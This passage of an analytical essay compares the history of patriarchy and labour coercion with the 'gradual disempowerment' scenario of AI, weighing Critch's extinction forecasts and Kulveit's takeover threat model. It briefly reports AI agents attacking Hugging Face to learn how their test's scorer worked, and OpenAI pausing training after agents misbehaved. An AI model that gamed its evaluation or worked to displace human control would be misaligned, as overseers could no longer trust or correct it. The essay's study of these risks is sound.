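Lerner thought women were subordinated partly because they were valuable. Following Meillassoux, she argued that once people farmed with ploughs, women and children became indispensable to production. Alesina and colleagues found that women in plough societies did less of the field work, which is compatible with Lerner's argument because families still needed children, and only women could bear them. Groups therefore wanted control over women's childbearing, and women became a resource, "acquired by men much as the land was acquired by men", as Lerner put it. She added that societies in which men and women had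 complementary roles had no way to force producers to produce more.

Peasants whose labour was valuable sometimes suffered the same fate. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, landowners cannot live off other people's labour unless the state stops workers from leaving. He had in mind Russia in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, where the government tied peasants to estates while new territory gave them somewhere else to go.

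When a worker's labour becomes more valuable, a landowner may turn to force to keep it. Suppose he must give her 40 units of grain a year to stop her from leaving for a neighbour's estate. Holding her by force would cost 55 units, with 50 for guards and 5 for her food, so he pays her the 40. If her work then becomes more valuable and the neighbours offer 80, force is cheaper than matching their offer. The worker gains from being needed only as long as nobody can stop her from leaving.

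England and Russia both had too few workers, yet English serfs became free while Russian peasants became serfs. Domar admitted that England was a difficulty for his theory. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky offered a model that could explain both outcomes. In their model, scarcity makes coercion more profitable but also improves the alternatives open to workers who escape, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

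Wives in Mesopotamia had poor alternatives to staying married. Their own kin had usually arranged the marriage, their children tied them to the husband's household, and under Hammurabi's laws a wife who sought a divorce could be drowned if officials judged against her. Kulveit and colleagues' claim therefore leaves out a condition. An institution that needs people has a reason to keep them alive and productive, but it has just as strong a reason to make sure they cannot refuse. Being needed helps people when they can credibly refuse to provide what the institution wants, as soldiers can when ordered to fire.

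### What being needed can secure

A defender of the scenario can retreat to a narrower claim, that being needed may secure survival, and bargaining power later on, but does not secure authority. Kulveit and colleagues accept that governments have seized property and revoked rights, and that ideologies have led people to genocide. They argue that even the worst institutions still relied on people, which left people with some influence, and that institutions that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed.

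Mesopotamian law fits the smaller claim fairly well. A Babylonian husband had to support a wife with *la'bum* disease for the rest of her life, and Assyrian sons had to feed a widowed mother who had been left with nothing. These rules kept women alive but gave them no say in making the law.

Even survival is less secure than the repaired claim suggests, because an institution can need a group without needing any particular member of it. Sugar planters in the Caribbean depended completely on enslaved workers, but while ships kept bringing replacements, many planters found it profitable to work people to death. Planters took more interest in births and infant deaths when the end of the British slave trade in 1807 threatened the supply of replacements. A whole group can also be at risk, even when others depend on its work. In 1932 and 1933 the Soviet government took grain from the Ukrainian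 peasants who grew it, and millions of them starved.

Women's bargaining power depended on more than being needed. Babylonian families needed mothers as much as Victorian families did, yet wives won control of their property only in the nineteenth century. If Doepke and Tertilt are right, the value of schooling had by then given men a reason to want mothers to have a say. The constant need for mothers cannot by itself explain such a late change, but it may have been a precondition. Lerner regarded most improvements in women's position as opportunities to "exert some leverage within the system of patriarchy", and women got much of that leverage from work, property and organisation.

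The history of women is good evidence that a group can be needed and still lack authority. It can't show whether a group can keep its leverage once it is no longer needed, because women never stopped being needed.

### When nobody needs the work

Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an extreme version of their scenario to "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Horses are a closer comparison for workers whom nobody needs, because farmers feed cattle in order to sell the milk and meat. American farmers kept about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors had replaced most of them. People have advantages that horses lacked, notably the ability to own property, vote and organise.

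When a landowner no longer needs a worker, he loses his reason to feed her or hold her by force. Tenants in the Scottish Highlands experienced both effects, sometimes on the same estates. Around 1800, landlords earned large sums from kelp, the ash of burnt seaweed and an industrial source of alkali. They needed tenants to gather the seaweed, and many supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After kelp prices collapsed in the following decades, landlords evicted many tenants, and some paid to ship them to Canada.

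Black farm workers in the American South made some gains as planters came to need them less. In *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999), Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie describe a bargain in which planters offered loyal workers credit, housing and protection from violence, much like the exchange Lerner called paternalistic dominance. Meanwhile, Southern congressmen obstructed federal welfare programmes that would have made those workers less dependent. Machines took over most cotton picking in the 1950s and 1960s. In Alston and Ferrie's account, planters then had less use for the bargain, and Southern opposition to welfare weakened.

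In both cases, many people who were no longer needed could move to places where others needed their work, such as Glasgow and Ontario, or Chicago and Detroit. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, displaced workers would have nowhere comparable to go. Nobody would have an economic reason to enslave them, so they would be better off than a Babylonian pawn in that respect, but they would have to live on property, public payments or other people's goodwill.

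How safe that would be depends heavily on politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It also suggests that taxing AI systems could cause less distortion than taxing people, because AI may have no clear sense of leisure and so no wish to work less. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which the vote fails to protect people. Robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons, promise their earnings to charity, and become the main producers and consumers of almost everything. People become a minority of the electorate, with little power even if they all vote together.

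No country lets robots vote, and people could keep refusing to allow it. A more likely weakness is that voters would keep their majority but the government would need nothing from them except their votes. Pensioners do well in roughly that position, but they have working children who support them. If everyone stopped being useful at once, nobody would have that support.

### Who gains

Patriarchy benefited people who had interests of their own. Lerner wrote that men as a group had rights in women that women as a group did not have in men. A Babylonian husband could recognise an advantage, defend it in court and leave it to his sons. AI systems, by contrast, may have no interest in ruling anyone. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked.

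AI's owners have interests, and they might gain from AI in much the same way that men gained from patriarchy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power in a small group of people, and they add that people might hand much of it to AI systems. Lerner's history fits the concentration of power much better, because those in power knew what they wanted from the people below them and used laws and punishments to get it.

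Critch's version of the scenario mixes the two. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate an economy that increasingly serves machines, and to gain power from it until they too die and are replaced by AI. Some would accept this out of selfishness or short-sightedness, some because they dislike humanity, and others because they regard AI systems as humanity's children. The AI could obey these people perfectly, so better control of AI would not solve the problem. Critch bases the range partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI. He believes more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. His personal impression is poor evidence of what developers would accept, and it is even less reliable for people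 outside the field.

The collaborators in Critch's scenario resemble the heads of Mesopotamian households, who accepted a king's rule and received authority at home in return. But those men and their descendants kept their gains for thousands of years, while Critch expects the collaborators to lose everything within a few decades to the AI they used to gain power.

Lerner's history comes closer to a loss of control to AI if the palace, rather than men, is treated as the winner. Kings, soldiers and husbands all served institutions that outlived them. Kulveit likewise expects AI systems inside a ministry to serve the ministry rather than the minister. But the palace still needed men to run it, and those men took a large share of the benefit.

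Concentrated human power could also be a stage on the way to a wider loss of control. The head of a company might let AI make more and more decisions to stay ahead of rivals, knowing that the company would eventually run without him. He might think a lifetime of wealth was worth it. Lerner's history would then be a guide to the period when he was still in charge, but a limited one, because men needed women's work and children, whereas the owners of capable machines might need very little from anyone else.

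### Violence and divided loyalties

In the ancient Near East, conquerors killed men and enslaved women, and officials could have a *harimtu* beaten for wearing a veil. Gradual disempowerment can begin without force. This is largely because much of the ancient violence kept valuable people from leaving or choosing for themselves, whereas in the AI scenario people's work is worth nothing, so there is no profit in capturing them.

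Force could still follow a peaceful beginning if people tried to take back land, electricity or political power that AI-run organisations were using. Critch includes armed conflict, along with pollution and resource exhaustion, among the ways an automated economy might finally kill people. The Mesopotamian case is little help in predicting when the violence would start.

Women found it hard to act together because they belonged to every class and had close ties to the men who had power over them. People facing AI are divided too, by nationality, occupation and wealth. A programmer whose savings are in an AI company's shares is in a position somewhat like that of a rich man's wife, since both have privileges to lose.

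Women's ties to men may also have worked in their favor. If Fernández is right, fathers helped to end coverture to protect their daughters, which most families could do only through a general change in the law. The owner of an AI company can protect his children by leaving them his shares, and an AI system has no human children to protect. Family affection would therefore do much less for strangers who had lost their work to machines.

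### A hundred generations or a few decades

The process Lerner describes took 2,500 years, or 100 generations of 25 years each, while Critch's forecast covers fewer than two generations. In 2024, Critch put the chance that humanity would fail to survive the development of AI at about 85 per cent. He attributed 35 percentage points to people losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human abilities, and the other 50 to a gradual handover to AI after such systems exist. He placed 40 of those 50 points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

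The two risks can be added because Critch assumes the gradual handover can happen only if humanity survives the earlier danger. In the 65 per cent of cases where humanity survives, he expects the handover to end in extinction about 77 per cent of the time (50 divided by 65). These numbers are his personal judgement, with no model behind them, and are far more pessimistic than any figure Kulveit and colleagues give.

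A reader of the Alignment Forum's copy of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* questioned how the deaths would come about. The reader argued that technology able to replace every human industry within a decade would probably also let someone kill everyone, deliberately or by accident, before factories had slowly crowded people out. This is a good objection to the last part of Critch's forecast, but it leaves open whether people would first lose most of their influence.

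The difference in speed would make disempowerment by AI easier to recognize but leave people much less time to act. Lerner's account depends on slow processes such as births and inheritance, and no one who lived through the changes could see more than a small fraction of them. In Critch's forecast, the period from 2030 to the last deaths is at most 20 years, so someone who was 20 at the beginning would be no older than 40 at the end and could compare the two. British women waited 52 years between Mill's petition of 1866 and their first votes for Parliament, more than twice as long as that whole period.

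Jedlička would distrust any timetable this exact. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he argues that such scenarios extend current trends and assume that people's attitudes won't change, although single events and organised resistance have often changed the course of history. AI development might branch, differ between countries or reverse. His criticism weakens Critch's dates more than the general worry, because a change of direction could also speed up the process.

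### Taking power back

Women won back legal rights partly because they could write, petition, raise money and withhold approval, and because men needed them as mothers and increasingly as workers. The sociologist Robert Max Jackson, in *Destined for Equality*, gives more of the credit to powerful men. Politicians passed property laws, employers hired more women, and educators admitted them, all to preserve or extend their own economic and political power. Jackson argues that states and businesses needed some kinds of inequality, such as differences in income and the authority of officials, but did not inherently need others.

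Jackson's argument suggests that those at the top may improve the position of others without being forced to. That could comfort people who fear AI, but an employer who hires women gets their work in return. If a machine could more cheaply provide everything a company gets from people, the company's self-interest will not lead it to include them. Jackson's account and the campaigners' account of women's rights differ about who brought about the change, but both describe women who had something to offer.

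Lerner held that legal reforms improve women's lives but will not basically change patriarchy without a much larger cultural revolution. By that standard, even the end of coverture is only a partial success, and she would have doubted that the reversal had gone far enough to serve as a model.

Engineers can retrain AI systems or switch them off, which women could never do with men. OpenAI twice paused training in 2026 after its agents misbehaved. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The metaphor fits AI well as long as someone can still reverse that decision.

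Redesigning AI helps most when the AI itself is at fault. In the gradual disempowerment scenario, however, each system may do exactly what its operator asked while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people want. If an insurer's AI rejected claims as instructed, the insurer would see nothing to fix. Changing the insurer's incentives would take political power. The ability to redesign AI also belongs mainly to the companies that make it, so if those companies are the ones gaining power, the people who most want a change will have little power to make it.

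Sienicki and Sienicki describe the agency people would need to keep as having working institutions through which they can influence important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates. People would not have to supervise every action or understand every component. Wives under coverture had little of this agency formally, but they could petition a parliament that depended on their husbands and sons. People would be worse off than those wives if parliament did not depend on any people.

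### An old trend or a new break

People who take gradual disempowerment seriously disagree about when it begins. Some see it as an old process that AI speeds up. Advertisers and trading firms have long used information about people to turn money into influence, companies already break laws when it is profitable, and most citizens cannot reliably get a particular data centre shut down. On this view, earlier cases of subordination are relevant because they are part of the same history.

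Others think the important change comes only when people become redundant, and Kulveit and colleagues lean this way. They write that earlier technologies made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks, while AI could become a better substitute for human thought in almost every role. If they are right, all of recorded history predates that change, and patriarchy can show how institutions treat people they need but offers little evidence of how they would treat people they no longer need.

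The two views also imply different evidence. A continuing trend should already be visible in who makes decisions and who gets the income. A break could arrive with little warning, like the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Ordinary economic figures in 2026 should therefore do little to reassure someone who expects a break, though this makes the expectation of a break harder to test.

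The dispute is partly about what control means. Requiring that a majority can quickly make an institution do a specific thing is too high a standard, because courts and constitutions exist partly to stop majorities from getting whatever they want at once. By that standard, most people lost control long ago or never had it. In a working democracy, a large majority that cared enough about a data centre could usually get a law passed. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, people in such countries still have agency, although they share it very unequally.

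The continuing trend is easier to support with present evidence, but much of it consists of some people gaining power over others, which could happen without AI. The break makes gradual disempowerment a distinct danger. Lerner's history is least useful for understanding the break, because women's subordination began and continued while their work was indispensable.

### One case chosen in hindsight

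Someone who starts with the AI scenario and looks for a slow, unplanned process that ended in subordination will find one. Patriarchy is an attractive choice because it was so large and lasted so long. But someone looking for one that ended in greater freedom could choose the disappearance of English serfdom and fill in a table of similarities about as well.

A match is evidence for the scenario only if it would be harder to find if the scenario were false. A determined person searching several thousand years of history would almost certainly find some group that lost power gradually, whether or not AI will have that effect, so finding one should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely the scenario is. The five similarities at the top of the table have the same weakness, because anyone who picks features after studying both cases will tend to pick those that match.

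Jedlička describes his historical analogies as mainly heuristic. They illustrate patterns that recur when technology changes, without implying that AI will repeat any one of them. Even used this way, the analogies favour memorable cases, such as the Luddites, over cases in which people adopted a machine and little changed.

A fairer test would choose cases by their starting conditions. A historian could collect episodes in which a ruling group stopped needing the work of a large part of the population, and only then find out what became of the people. The collection would include the Highland tenants and the Southern cotton workers, whose outcomes were very different, along with handloom weavers and the farm labourers whom threshing machines replaced. It would also have to include episodes that left few records because no disaster followed. Women under patriarchy would not qualify, because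 no ruling group ever stopped needing them.
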